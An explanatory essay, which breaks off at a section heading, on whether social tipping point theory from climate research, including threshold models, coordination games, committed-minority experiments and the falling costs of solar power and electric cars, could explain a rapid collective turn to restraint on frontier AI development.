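# Positive social tipping points and the prospect of rapid collective restraint on AI

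## What a social tipping point is and why it might matter for AI risk

A social tipping point is a threshold past which a change in a norm, technology, law or business practice reinforces itself and spreads without further pushing. Below the threshold, campaigners and governments have to win over each person or firm, and many revert once the effort stops. Past it, each one that changes makes the next more likely to follow. In *Why some tipping points may be positive for the planet*, the climate scientist Tim Lenton (2025) compares it to leaning back on a chair, where a small nudge near the balance point is enough to leave the sitter on the floor.

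Climate researchers had long studied tipping points in ice sheets, forests and ocean currents. Some went on to ask whether societies could tip too, and whether someone could tip them deliberately, fast enough to cut emissions in time. The same question arises for artificial intelligence, where a small number of companies and governments are racing to build ever more capable systems. Many of the people involved say they would prefer a slower pace, but nobody wants to slow down alone. The question is whether they could adopt restraint quickly and together. Restraint here means any deliberate slowing, limiting or halting of the development of the most capable AI, by companies or by law.

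### Feedback, threshold, persistence

Even scientists use the term "tipping point" loosely. *Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholars* (Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues, 2018) found 23 distinct features in existing definitions. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) cut the list to three: self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold, and persistence.

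Reinforcing feedback is a loop in which each step of a change makes the next step more likely. Whether the change keeps spreading depends on the loop's strength. Abrams and colleagues write the loop as Δx(t+1) = g × Δx(t), where Δx is the size of the latest change and g, the gain, is how much further change each unit of change causes. Suppose ten firms adopt a new practice. If g is 0.5, they bring in five more, those five bring in two or three, and the spread stops at about twenty firms. If g is 1.2, the ten bring in twelve, the twelve bring in about fourteen, and the practice keeps spreading until no firms are left to adopt it. Most social systems also contain balancing feedback, which pushes the system back towards where it was. The tipping point is where the reinforcing loops begin to outweigh the balancing ones.

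The threshold usually varies with conditions. For electric cars, Abrams and colleagues list six factors that shift it, including the price gap with petrol cars, the density of chargers and what the neighbours drive. Where petrol is expensive and subsidies are generous, sales can take off even with few chargers. Quoting a single critical percentage for a whole society means assuming that everything else stays fixed.

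Persistence means that a change lasts after the push that caused it ends. It often comes with hysteresis, which means that undoing a change takes more than reversing its cause. If fertiliser has turned a lake green, for example, the inflow of fertiliser usually has to fall far below the level that triggered the change before the water clears. Social changes tend to be easier to reverse. The users of a messaging platform can all leave if they manage to coordinate, which is difficult but much easier than regrowing an ice sheet.

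Speed is deliberately not on the list. The collapse of an ice sheet can take millennia and still count as tipping. Smartphones spread worldwide in a few years, helped by network effects and lock-in, but Abrams and colleagues don't count this as tipping because it lacked a sharp threshold. A government can also change behaviour overnight by decree, with no feedback loop involved. Smith, Folke and colleagues (2026), in *Criticality and critical agency in societal tipping processes towards sustainability*, distinguish tipping from the effects of carbon taxes and regulatory bans, which work through direct control. By the same reasoning, a law that halted the training of the largest AI models might be a very effective restraint, but it would be part of a tipping process only if it set off further change, such as by making it easier for other countries to pass the same law.

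A positive tipping point is a social tipping point whose result people judge beneficial. "Positive" here does not refer to positive feedback, the engineering term for feedback that reinforces a change, which can drive bank runs as well as the spread of solar power. In their introduction to the subject in the Global Tipping Points report, Smith, Powell and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that "positive" is a value judgement and that these changes create losers as well as winners. Fossil fuel workers are the usual example of the losers.

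Most people who work on climate policy agree that emissions should fall, even if they dispute who should bear the cost, but there is no similar agreement that AI development should be restrained. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that people can keep control of AI without drastic policy measures. On that view, a sudden collective halt would be an expensive mistake. Calling a turn to restraint "positive" therefore assumes that the most capable AI is dangerous enough to justify the losses from delaying it.

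### Granovetter's crowd

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) gave the simplest account of how a group's threshold arises from the people in it. Each person in the model has a threshold, which is the share of others who must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of zero will act even if no one else has, while someone with a threshold of 80% will wait until 80% of the others have acted.

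In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person at 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person at 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person at 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the person at 0 still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one participant.

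The average threshold in the square has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, so no one could distinguish the two crowds with an opinion poll. Granovetter remarks that reporters would describe one crowd as a mob of radicals and the other as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens. Both descriptions would be wrong, because the crowds differ only by a gap at one point in the distribution of thresholds. Similar groups can therefore behave very differently, and a group's behavior is poor evidence of what its members want.

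Granovetter showed that the effect also occurs in less contrived crowds. His general rule is r(t+1) = F[r(t)], meaning that the share of people who act in the next round equals the share whose thresholds are at or below the share acting now. He applied it to thresholds that follow a bell curve with a mean of 25. When the curve is narrow, the riot stops at about six people. As the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100, although the average threshold hasn't changed. He also considered random gatherings of 100 people from a city where thresholds are spread as evenly as in the first crowd. In just over half of these gatherings, nobody riots or only one person does, because the gathering happens to lack an instigator or a first follower.

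Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, point out that the 1978 paper contained no empirical test, and they question its assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. In their version, people occasionally act against their thresholds. A little of this noise removed most of the unpredictability, because someone eventually acts before their threshold is reached and the cascade continues. The effect grows with the size of the group, so it is more reassuring about a population of millions than about a handful of AI companies.

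Granovetter thought his model was most useful for cases where people on average clearly favour an action but do not take it. Restraint on AI looks like such a case. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but that development continues. Macy and Evtushenko describe an extreme case in which every member of a group would act after seeing just one other person do so, but nobody ever acts because no one is willing to go first.

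According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, one demand of protesters outside AI companies is that chief executives commit to pausing if everyone else does too. In Granovetter's model, this is the highest threshold a person can have and still be willing to act. If a hundred chief executives all had this threshold, none would pause, even though all of them wanted to. They could solve this by exchanging their conditional promises openly, with some way to check them, so that every condition is met at once. Granovetter's rioters can't do this because they respond only to what others have already done.

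Openness also matters because private agreement does little for people who do not know it exists. A 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, says its purpose is to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose the rush to superintelligence. Common knowledge is something everyone knows, knows that others know, and so on.

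### Racing, restraint and the share that tips

Around the time of Granovetter's paper, the economist Thomas Schelling was working on critical mass, the share of a group that must adopt a change before the rest follow. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, his main finding was that the same people with the same preferences may settle into any of several stable patterns of behavior. Some simple algebra shows how this could work for AI.

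Suppose a share p of AI developers practise restraint. Each of them gains b times p, which is little for a company that stops alone and a lot when nearly everyone stops, because the danger recedes only then. A developer that races gains a fixed amount c whatever the others do. A developer therefore does better by restraint when bp is greater than c, or equivalently when p is greater than c/b. If b is 100 and c is 30, the critical share is 30%.

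If 20% of developers hold back, they earn 20 each while the racers earn 30, so they drift back to racing. If 40% hold back, they earn 40 each, and the racers join them to earn more. Universal racing and universal restraint are both stable. Everyone earns 100 under universal restraint and only 30 under universal racing, but that difference alone does not move developers from one to the other. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each party does best by doing what enough others do, so more than one outcome can be stable. The 30% threshold depends on the payoffs chosen for this example, and would be 60% if racing earned 60. It is unrelated to the well-known 25% figure from laboratory experiments on committed minorities.

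The same numbers produce hysteresis. If everyone is racing (p = 0), the payoff from restraint is zero, so any positive reward for racing, c, keeps the race going. Restraint can spread unaided only if c falls to 0, because then the first developer to stop loses nothing and the others gain by joining. If everyone is already restrained, each developer earns 100, and c has to rise above 100 before anyone gains by breaking away.

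| Reward for racing (c) | Share needed before restraint pays | If everyone starts by racing | If everyone starts by restraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any share above zero | One developer's restraint sets off the rest | Restraint holds |
| 30 | More than 30% | Racing continues | Restraint holds |
| 90 | More than 90% | Racing continues | Restraint holds |
| 110 | No share is enough | Racing continues | Restraint collapses |

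Between 0 and 100, then, the payoffs alone do not determine the outcome, which depends on which arrangement was already in place. This makes tipping attractive to anyone who wants restraint, because a single large enough push can establish an arrangement that can then withstand temptations that would have prevented it from forming. It also makes a collapse hard to reverse. If restraint collapses when the reward reaches 110, lowering the reward to 90, or even to 30, will not restore it.

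The model's weak spot is its assumption that the payoff from racing, c, is fixed. A company that keeps racing while its rivals stop may pick up their customers and staff, so the payoff from racing may rise as restraint spreads, which is a balancing feedback. If racing pays 30 + 50p, restraint does better only when 100p exceeds 30 + 50p, so the critical share doubles to 60%. If racing pays 30 + 100p, it beats restraint by 30 at every value of p. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating whatever the others do, although all would gain if all cooperated. This game has no critical mass, so a push of any size towards restraint will unravel unless somebody changes the payoffs, for instance with penalties for racing.

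The argument over whether AI restraint can tip is largely about which of these games the developers are in. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a global halt, argues in its *Theory of Change* that race dynamics prevent a pause because companies and countries badly want to be first, and that experts and the public are not the obstacle. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) likewise treats the combination of safety commitments and accelerating development as a coordination failure. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that self-interest could itself drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. A government that expects the winner to lose control of its own creation has little reason to want to win, so it is less tempted to race on alone, or not tempted at all. Which game the players are in therefore depends partly on what they believe about the technology,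 and those beliefs can change faster than the industry.

The number of companies also matters. If five equal companies were racing, two of them would make up 40% of the field, enough to tip the rest in the simple version of a tipping point. But a single company that refused to follow, with 20% of the field, might gain most of the rewards.

### The proposal for AI

The proposal is that developers and governments may be in something close to a coordination game, stuck at the bad outcome. A fairly small push might carry restraint past its critical share, after which it would spread by itself. The push could come from a few companies that stop, a group of states that sign an agreement, or employees who refuse to take part. It should come soon, because the reward for racing rises as businesses and governments grow dependent on AI. For example, a coalition of a third is enough at c = 30 but falls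 apart at c = 60.

No one appears to have argued explicitly that a positive social tipping point could produce rapid collective restraint on AI. The ideas behind the argument come from two literatures that rarely overlap. Climate research supplies the theory and the idea of triggering a tipping point deliberately. Smith, Powell and colleagues describe human systems that the international community is actively encouraging to tip. They acknowledge that the evidence is strongest for solar power, wind power and electric cars, and less well established for other human systems, which would include restraint on AI. Global Tipping Points describes two forms of positive tipping point, the rapid arrival of something people want and a move away from something harmful, and restraint on AI would be the second.

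The closest work on AI is *An audacious singularity analogy* (2025) by the futurist David Wood. He observes that nobody had to beg energy users to make sacrifices once clean power could be cheaper than dirty power. He hopes developers will likewise move to safer kinds of AI, built without autonomy or a will of their own, once these can deliver the benefits people want. Wood concedes that this oversimplifies, since entrenched interests resist in both cases. His analogy also concerns substitution, and it is much easier to persuade people to substitute than to abstain. Restraint alone gives the first mover nothing. In the model, a safer product that earns its maker 20 even when nobody else has switched lowers the critical share from 30% to 10%, and one that earns more than 30 removes the threshold.

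*Overton window shift amnesia*, by Holly Elmore, is about norms rather than products. Elmore, who organises PauseAI US, recalls AI safety experts in Berkeley saying in about 2023 that a pause was nearly impossible, and describes how much opinion had shifted by mid-2026. She compares this to same-sex marriage in the United States, which went from a fringe cause to settled fact so quickly that many people forgot they had ever opposed it. Elmore expects that pausing AI will also "feel impossible until it feels inevitable". That is a fair description of how a tipping point feels to people living through it, but it doesn't identify a threshold or a feedback loop. It also doesn't distinguish causes that will succeed from those that will fail, since both can feel impossible.

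*How the AI safety community can counter safety washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges activists to have plans ready for a sharp shift in which opinions are acceptable, most plausibly after an AI disaster. Some want to copy the climate movement's methods and build broad public appeal, though Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes disagreement within AI safety about this.

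Climate researchers have become warier of the idea of a trigger. Smith, Folke and colleagues call it potentially very risky to presume that a targeted intervention will steer a society to the intended result. They doubt that anyone can usually find a single threshold in a social system, and they think societies often move onto new, open-ended paths rather than into the second stable state found in simple models. This directly challenges the table above. They recommend studying how ready a system is to tip, which they call its criticality, and increasing that readiness by building up alternatives, developing people's capacities and weakening whatever holds the old order in place. Even the cleverest trigger fails if the system isn't ready, whereas an accident may be enough to tip one that is. For AI, this would make methods of verifying a pause, draft treaties and a credible plan for what companies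 do during a halt higher priorities than the search for an ideal trigger.

### What a precedent has to show

Many changes, both in history and in laboratory experiments, have been called tipping points. Five questions help judge how useful each one is as a guide to AI: what reinforced the change, where the threshold lay and whether anyone knew it beforehand, how long the change took, whether people's conduct changed as well as their opinions, and whether the change lasted. Abrams and colleagues similarly ask about feedback, threshold and persistence, but also ask whose values make the outcome good or bad.

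Of the five demands, the hardest to meet is that someone should have known the threshold in advance. Campaigners need at least a rough estimate before the change speeds up, when the threshold is much harder to identify than in hindsight. Granovetter's two crowds suggest how hard that could be even with excellent polling. Duration matters because a change that took two decades to build and two years to finish is a discouraging precedent for people who believe they have only two years.

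In this field, opinion can easily shift without any change in conduct. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a post warning about the race to superintelligence, which passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares that with the 6.1 million views for a nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024. *Time* soon afterwards titled its report on the industry's alarm *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), taking the metaphor for granted. Lichtenberg is more careful, and points to research on cascades, in which a belief gains plausibility merely because people keep encountering it, and which can make agreement look far wider than it is. A cascade of attention has a reinforcing loop and may well have a threshold, but it can still happen without delaying a single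 training run.

A change has lasted only if it continues after the pressure for it ends. In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. If the companies had agreed but all returned to full speed in the seventh month, they would have shown restraint without passing a tipping point.

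## Committed minorities in laboratory experiments

Social thresholds are easier to locate in a laboratory, where an experimenter can set up many small societies, vary the number of people in each who keep to a new behaviour whatever others do (the committed minority), and see which societies tip. One such experiment is the main source of the popular claim that 25% of a society can change the rest.

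### The naming game

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 194 people, recruited online and divided into ten groups of 20 to 30. Everyone in a group saw the same photograph of a face. In each round the software paired the players at random, and both partners typed a name for the face without conferring. Each player earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they differed, though nobody's total could fall below zero. The players then saw the name their partner had typed and got a new partner. They did not know how big the group was or what anyone outside their own pair had chosen, and they earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed.

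Every group settled on a single name anyway. The experimenters counted a name as established once no more than two players were using any other. Planted players then typed a different name, such as Mary, until the game ended. The new name was no better or worse than the old one.

In five groups the planted players made up less than 25% of the total, and all five attempts failed. By the last round, an average of only 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name. In the other five groups the minority was between 25% and 31%, and every attempt succeeded. Minorities of 25% to 27% won over 72% to 100% of the ordinary players, and the minority of 31% won over all of them. In one pair of groups, the group where the attempt succeeded had only one more planted player than the group where it failed.

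The result is clean, but the experiment was small, since the statistical sample is ten groups rather than 194 people. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the threshold could lie anywhere between those two figures. More impressively, Centola and colleagues had predicted roughly where it would fall, using players' behaviour in earlier naming games on the same website.

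### Why a quarter can be enough

Their prediction came from a simple model in which each ordinary player remembers the last few names that partners used and plays the most common one. With a memory of 12 names, the model correctly predicted about 80% of the real players' choices.

The minority doesn't need to exceed half the group, because each player judges which name is more common from a sample of only 12. Small samples vary a good deal, so the new name can be the more common one in a player's sample even when most of the group still uses the old one.

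Suppose a quarter of the group always types the new name. Ordinary players will have heard it about three times on average in the last 12 rounds, but a few will have heard it much more often. If players toss a coin when the two names tie, about 3.4% of the ordinary players will switch, which raises the share of the group using the new name from 25% to 27.6%. At that level, 5.4% of the ordinary players hear it often enough to use it, so the share rises to 29%. The increases get smaller for a while but never reach zero, and then they grow until everybody has switched. If the committed minority is only a fifth of the group, the share stops rising at about 21%. The threshold is about 24.2%, which matches what Centola and colleagues found in simulations of large populations.

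A longer memory makes the old name harder to displace, because a larger sample is less likely to be unrepresentative. The minority needs to be a little over 10% of the group with a memory of four names, and about 40% with a memory of 100.

Group size matters much less. The simulated threshold is the same for 1,000 people as for 100,000. In small groups, chance makes the threshold less sharp, and adding one person to the minority changes its share by a large step, such as from 20% to 25% in a group of 20. In a sparser network, where each person meets only ten others, the threshold is slightly lower but still above 20%.

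A minority's success also depends on how long the game lasts. The real games averaged about 45 rounds. In simulations of that length, minorities of between 25% and 30% did not always win, but nearly all of them had won after 100 rounds.

### The earlier figure of 10%

Seven years earlier, *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) had put the critical share at about 10%. This was a purely mathematical result about simulated people, who can hold opinion A, opinion B or both. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker voices an opinion to a randomly chosen listener. If the listener already holds that opinion, both drop any other; otherwise, the listener adds it. The committed minority always voices A and never changes its opinion.

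In this model, someone who holds only B becomes open to A after hearing it once, and may abandon B after hearing A a second time. In the naming experiment, a player with a memory of 12 had to hear the new name about as often as the old one before switching. According to Centola and colleagues, this decision rule is the only difference between the two models, so the gap between 10% and 25% reflects how much evidence people need before they change. Xie and colleagues thought their rule best suited to cases where people lose little by changing their minds or do so without deliberation. That may describe slang quite well, but it poorly describes a company deciding whether to stop training its next AI model.

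Their paper also shows that the time to full agreement depends on whether the committed minority exceeds a critical share. The exact share is 9.8% for a large population in which anyone can meet anyone. Above that threshold, the time grows with the logarithm of the population, so doubling the number of people adds only a fixed delay, while below it the time grows exponentially, so doubling the population roughly squares the time. A minority below the threshold can still win by chance in a small group, but in a large one this would take so long that it would practically never happen.

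### When people have a stake in the old norm

Names for a photograph are among the easiest conventions to change. In the commentary *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy*, Efferson (2021) compares them to the side of the road people drive on. At 04:50 on 3 September 1967, Sweden required its drivers to stop and move slowly from the left side to the right. They drove on at 05:00 and have stayed on the right ever since. Changes like this are unusually easy because people want only to match one another, all of them want this equally, and their preferences don't shift.

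In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2020; final version 2021), Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler dropped all three conditions. They ran 54 experimental societies, most with 20 members, using 1,020 students at the University of California, San Diego. In each round the players met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. After each round, every player who still preferred blue had a 10% chance of switching permanently to preferring green. By round 8 a majority could be expected to prefer green, and by round 31, the last, almost everyone did. The players knew all this from the start, so nobody stuck to blue through ignorance of how preferences were changing.

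*Social Change and the Conformity Trap* (2017), an earlier draft, gives the exact payoffs. A player's preferred colour paid 30 points and the other colour 20, with each point worth 3 cents. If two partners chose different colours, each also lost 4 points for every person in the society who had chosen the opposite colour. The first person to try green in a society of 20 therefore gained 10 points but lost 76.

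These numbers give the tipping threshold, the share q of green players above which an ordinary player who prefers green does better by choosing it. Choosing green earns 30 points, minus a penalty of 76 × (1 − q) if the partner chooses blue, which happens with probability 1 − q. Choosing blue earns 20 points, minus a penalty of 76q if the partner chooses green, which happens with probability q. Green is better when 30 − 76(1 − q)² is greater than 20 − 76q², which simplifies to q > 0.5 − 0.5 × 10/76, or about 43%. More generally, the threshold is 0.5 minus half the ratio of the benefit of change to the maximum penalty, so it falls when the benefit is larger or the penalty is smaller.

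Andreoni and colleagues ran six societies in each of nine conditions.

| Condition | What differed from the baseline | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 43% | 0 |
| Higher benefit | Green paid 50 points to those who preferred it | 30% | 6 |
| Lower penalty | 1 point per opponent instead of 4 | 23% | 5 |
| Players set the penalty | 1, 4 or 7 points per opponent | 40% on average | 1 |
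| Poll | A vote on the preferred colour in round 14 | 43% | 5 |
| Public awareness | Information on how preferences had shifted in other societies | 43% | 4 |
| Small society | 10 members instead of 20 | 43% | 3 |
| Reward for instigators | A bonus for the four who stuck longest with the winning colour | 43% | 3 |
| Fast feedback | Totals for each colour shown at once, not a round later | 43% | 1 |

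In the baseline condition, all six societies were still playing blue at the end, although nearly every member would have earned more if everyone had switched. In every society a few players tried green, never more than three at a time, and gave up. Of the 12 societies with a lower threshold, 11 switched to green.

This experiment had no planted minority. The first movers had to come forward by themselves, at their own expense, and most would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue throughout. They tended to tolerate risk and dislike conforming. The model predicts that there will be enough of them if the tipping threshold is below about 35% of the group, and that above this level the chance of change drops quickly to zero. The 35% is the highest threshold that a group is likely to reach without help, not another estimate of the critical mass.

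The model was right about 23 of the 24 societies in the first four conditions. It did less well on the other five conditions, where the incentives to match were the same as in the baseline. The unadjusted model would predict no change there, but 16 of the 30 societies changed. The difference was in people's expectations of one another, which the researchers could estimate only afterwards.

The poll was the most effective of these interventions. The players already knew that most of them probably preferred green by round 14, so they learned little from the poll beyond the current count. Perhaps more usefully, it gave them an obvious moment to switch together. The public awareness condition worked nearly as well. VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, the researchers' own summary, counts ten successes in these two conditions rather than nine.

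Two results are discouraging. Fast feedback reduced the number of attempts to start a change, apparently because would-be leaders learned sooner that nobody was following. Players also set the penalties too high when they could choose them. Those who preferred green but were still playing blue chose penalties at least as harsh as the ones chosen by players who preferred blue. They were trying to avoid the costly period of mismatches that switching would bring, so they punished anyone who started it. Players who had just suffered a large loss were especially likely to raise the penalty.

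People can also lose more during a long transition than they gain from it. The small societies changed in half the cases, but so slowly that their members earned less on average than those in any other condition.

### Can 25% change a society?

Centola and colleagues wrote that they did not expect 25% to be a universal threshold, and that the threshold would differ between settings. The title of one forum post, *Social tipping points are probably overrated*, is a fair response to much of what others have since claimed about the number.

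In a recent review, *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*, Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025) found average tipping points of 24% in modelling studies and 27% in empirical ones. They defined tipping as a change in which a minority under 50% grows into a majority, which guarantees an average below one half. The averages also cover only cases that tipped, so they don't show how often a minority of 25% fails. They therefore support the popular version less than they seem to. The review's range, from 10% to 43%, is more informative.

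Other work widens this range further. *Multistability, intermittency, and hybrid transitions in social contagion models on hypergraphs* cites changes in English and Spanish usage that began with as little as 0.3% of the population. In the model in *Control of Complex Social Systems via Committed Minorities and Opinion Broadcast* (2026), the minority needed ranges from a small group to almost half the population, depending on the settings. No one appears to have published a direct replication of the naming experiment with human participants in 2025 or 2026. Recent research has mostly extended the models, for instance to people who move around. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) notes that populations of language models also tip in the same game.

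The popular claim also tends to be vague about who makes up the 25%. In the experiment, they were people who used the new name in every round and could not be persuaded to stop. A quarter of respondents agreeing with a statement in an opinion poll shows much weaker commitment.

Some divided societies may have no tipping point at all. Ehret, Constantino and colleagues, in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, ran a matching game around the 2020 US presidential election, with groups made up entirely of Republicans or entirely of Democrats. Once a group had settled on one of two options, the experimenters changed the payoffs of some randomly chosen members so that they always earned more from the other. When the options had neutral labels, @ and #, the change spread well beyond those members. When the payoffs were the same but the labels were images of a triumphant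 Trump and a triumphant Biden, it did not spread, and the groups remained in costly disagreement.

Differences in people's preferences can have a similar effect, even without party labels. The University of Lausanne describes an experiment with 1,400 participants in which some patterns of preferences sharply limited how much change a small intervention could set off.

### How far this applies to AI companies and states

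In the naming game, nobody preferred the old name or profited from it, and all participants interacted on equal terms. None of these conditions holds in the race to build more capable AI.

In further simulations by Centola and colleagues, committed minorities could still replace the old name when ordinary players valued it twice as much as the new one, though they needed to be only slightly larger. When players valued the new name twice as much, a minority of less than 10% was enough. A safer product would similarly lower the critical share for AI developers.

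But those simulated players still gained nothing unless they matched. The formula from the blue and green game also gives the threshold when the new behaviour itself lowers a player's payoff. Suppose each company loses 10 points through restraint instead of gaining 10, and the maximum penalty for differing from the others stays at 76. The threshold rises from 43% to 57%, so a minority can no longer tip the rest. If each company loses 76 points or more, no share is large enough. The safety that everyone gains from restraint does little to lower this threshold, because a company that keeps racing also gets most of that safety.

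The formula also assumes that a mismatch hurts both sides. When one player typed the old name and the other typed the new one, both lost 10 cents, but a company that races alone may profit from it. Unless a law or large customers penalized racing alone, there would be no pressure to conform to restraint, however many companies adopted it.

The third difference is that the leading AI companies are few and unequal, and they watch one another closely. The threshold in the naming game fell to a quarter because players judged the group from small samples, and some overestimated how popular the new name was. Companies that can see what every rival is doing are unlikely to make that mistake. In the model, players with perfect information about the group would switch only once more than half the group used the new name. The formula for the blue and green game also gives a threshold of one half when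 neither colour pays more.

The planted players also lost nothing by staying committed, whereas a company that stopped alone would lose revenue every month and might lose its investors before anyone followed. The naming games took about 45 rounds, which would be more than 11 years if companies reconsidered their position once a quarter.

States share most of these difficulties. In addition, if governments come to treat winning the AI race as part of their national identity, a proposal for restraint that seems to come from a rival may do no better than the Trump and Biden labels did.

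The experiments apply better to the people inside AI companies. Researchers' norms about what to publish, what to test before release and what work to refuse are partly conventions among colleagues who meet constantly and need to get along. Centola and colleagues suggest that their findings may apply to organisations of this kind, which have clear boundaries and reward people for coordinating with their peers. A determined quarter of a research team might well change how the team works. It is less certain that they could change what the company does, because executives and investors have a stake in the old behaviour, and the players in the experiments had none.

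The findings about expectations probably generalize best, because they do not depend on any particular percentage. Failed attempts in the laboratory had almost no visible effect, even when the minority was only one person short of the number needed. A campaign that has changed little so far may therefore be close to success or far from it, and observers cannot tell which from its results alone. Polls can help, but respondents in the successful one were about to make the choice themselves, and they answered immediately before making it. Surveys of AI researchers mostly reach people who do not make the decision, and they set no date for acting on the answer.

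Because so few companies are involved, experiments with a handful of players may be a closer match than those with groups of 20. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes an earlier experiment in which groups of six had to contribute enough money to avert a simulated climate disaster. For the first three rounds, the software made three players pay the maximum and the other three pay nothing. When the players could then choose for themselves, those who had paid nothing still contributed much less than the others. In another version, players could announce twice during the game how much they intended to give. These pledges were not binding, but groups that could make them were much more likely to avoid the disaster.

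## Solar power and electric cars: change driven by falling costs

The strongest evidence for positive tipping points outside the laboratory comes from solar panels and electric cars. Conformity matters much less here than it did in the naming game. People buy these products largely because they have become cheap, which is itself largely a result of earlier purchases.

### How a falling price can produce a threshold

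As manufacturers make more solar panels, their engineers find small improvements and bigger factories spread fixed costs over more panels, so each panel costs less. The lower price attracts new buyers, whose orders pay for more production, and the price falls again. In the early years solar power costs more than other sources, so governments have to make up the difference with subsidies. Once the new technology costs no more than the old one, which economists call cost parity, buyers choose it without subsidies.

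Wright's law, described by the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright in 1936, holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total output since the start of production doubles. As a formula, C = C₀ × (Q/Q₀)^(−b), where C₀ is the cost when total output was Q₀, C is the cost once it has reached Q, and b measures how fast producers learn. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, b is about 0.32, and ten doublings multiply total output by 1,024 and reduce the cost to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its starting level. Solar panel prices have fallen faster than in this example, dropping by a quarter for each doubling of installed capacity, according to the University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*. At that rate, ten doublings reduce the price to about 6% of its starting level.

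Small differences in the learning rate matter a great deal to a technology that starts out at three times the price of its rival.

| Fall in cost per doubling | Cost left after ten doublings | Doublings needed to reach a third of the starting cost | Growth in total output this takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 10.4 | About 1,400-fold |
| 20% | 11% | 4.9 | About 30-fold |
| 25% | 6% | 3.8 | About 14-fold |

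If total output doubles every three years, which is roughly solar's pace, the technology in the bottom row catches up with its rival in under 12 years, while the one in the top row takes about 31. *Positive Tipping Points* (Alkemade, Constantino and colleagues, 2025), the part of the Exeter report on clean technology and behaviour, explains that learning is fastest for modular products that factories can mass-produce, such as panels and batteries, and slower for complex projects that engineers have to adapt to each site, such as nuclear power stations.

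Early doublings also cost little. Going from 1 gigawatt to 2 cuts the price by the same percentage as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so a modest subsidy in a tiny market can have a large effect on price by paying for several doublings.

The threshold comes from how buyers respond to price, since Wright's law describes a smooth curve without one. At solar's learning rate, 1% more total output lowers the price by about 0.4%, so a 1% price cut has to raise sales by about 2.4% for sales to keep pace with total output. When solar power costs three times as much as power from the grid, a small price cut attracts only a few buyers, such as the owners of remote cabins. Near parity, the same cut can attract electricity companies that choose the lowest bid. The gain of the loop can therefore rise past 1 as the price approaches parity, even with the same learning rate.

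The gain can fall again later, because solar panels in the same region all produce most of their power around midday, so the more of them there are, the less that power is worth. Alkemade and colleagues cite estimates that solar power sometimes earns only 60% as much per unit as the average power source. Cheap batteries counteract this by storing the midday surplus until evening. Battery packs cost $115 per kilowatt-hour in 2024, 84% less than in 2014. The growth in electric cars caused most of that drop, so the feedback loop for electric cars can also strengthen the one for solar power.

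### The record

The Global Tipping Points Reports, led by Tim Lenton at the University of Exeter, are the main attempt to track these changes. The first came out in 2023. The second, by 160 contributors in 23 countries, came out shortly before the COP30 climate summit in 2025.

At the end of 2024 the world had 1,865 gigawatts of solar capacity, more than 30% above the year before. China installed 277 of the 452 gigawatts added that year. Solar also grew fast in poorer countries. Pakistan, for example, imported 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024. According to Alkemade and colleagues, 21 countries now get more than 15% of their electricity from solar power, up from three in 2020.

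Electric cars have spread much less evenly.

| Market | Electric share of new cars sold in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Norway | 88% |
| Denmark | 56% |
| China | More than 50% from July onwards |
| United Kingdom | Almost 30% |
| European Union | About 20% |
| United States | Just over 10% |
| World | Just over 20% |

The Norwegian figure counts only cars that run entirely on batteries, while the others include hybrids, which also burn petrol. Without hybrids, the British share was almost 20%. China fits the theory of cost parity best. The median battery car there cost about $24,000, around $700 less than the median petrol car, while in many other markets battery cars still cost more to buy.

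Electric cars' share of sales is also much higher than their share of cars on the road, because people keep a car for years. In 2024, about a third of the cars in use in Norway were electric, compared with about a tenth in China and about 4% worldwide. A market can tip long before the outcome people care about, in this case the amount of petrol burned, changes much.

### What governments did to the threshold

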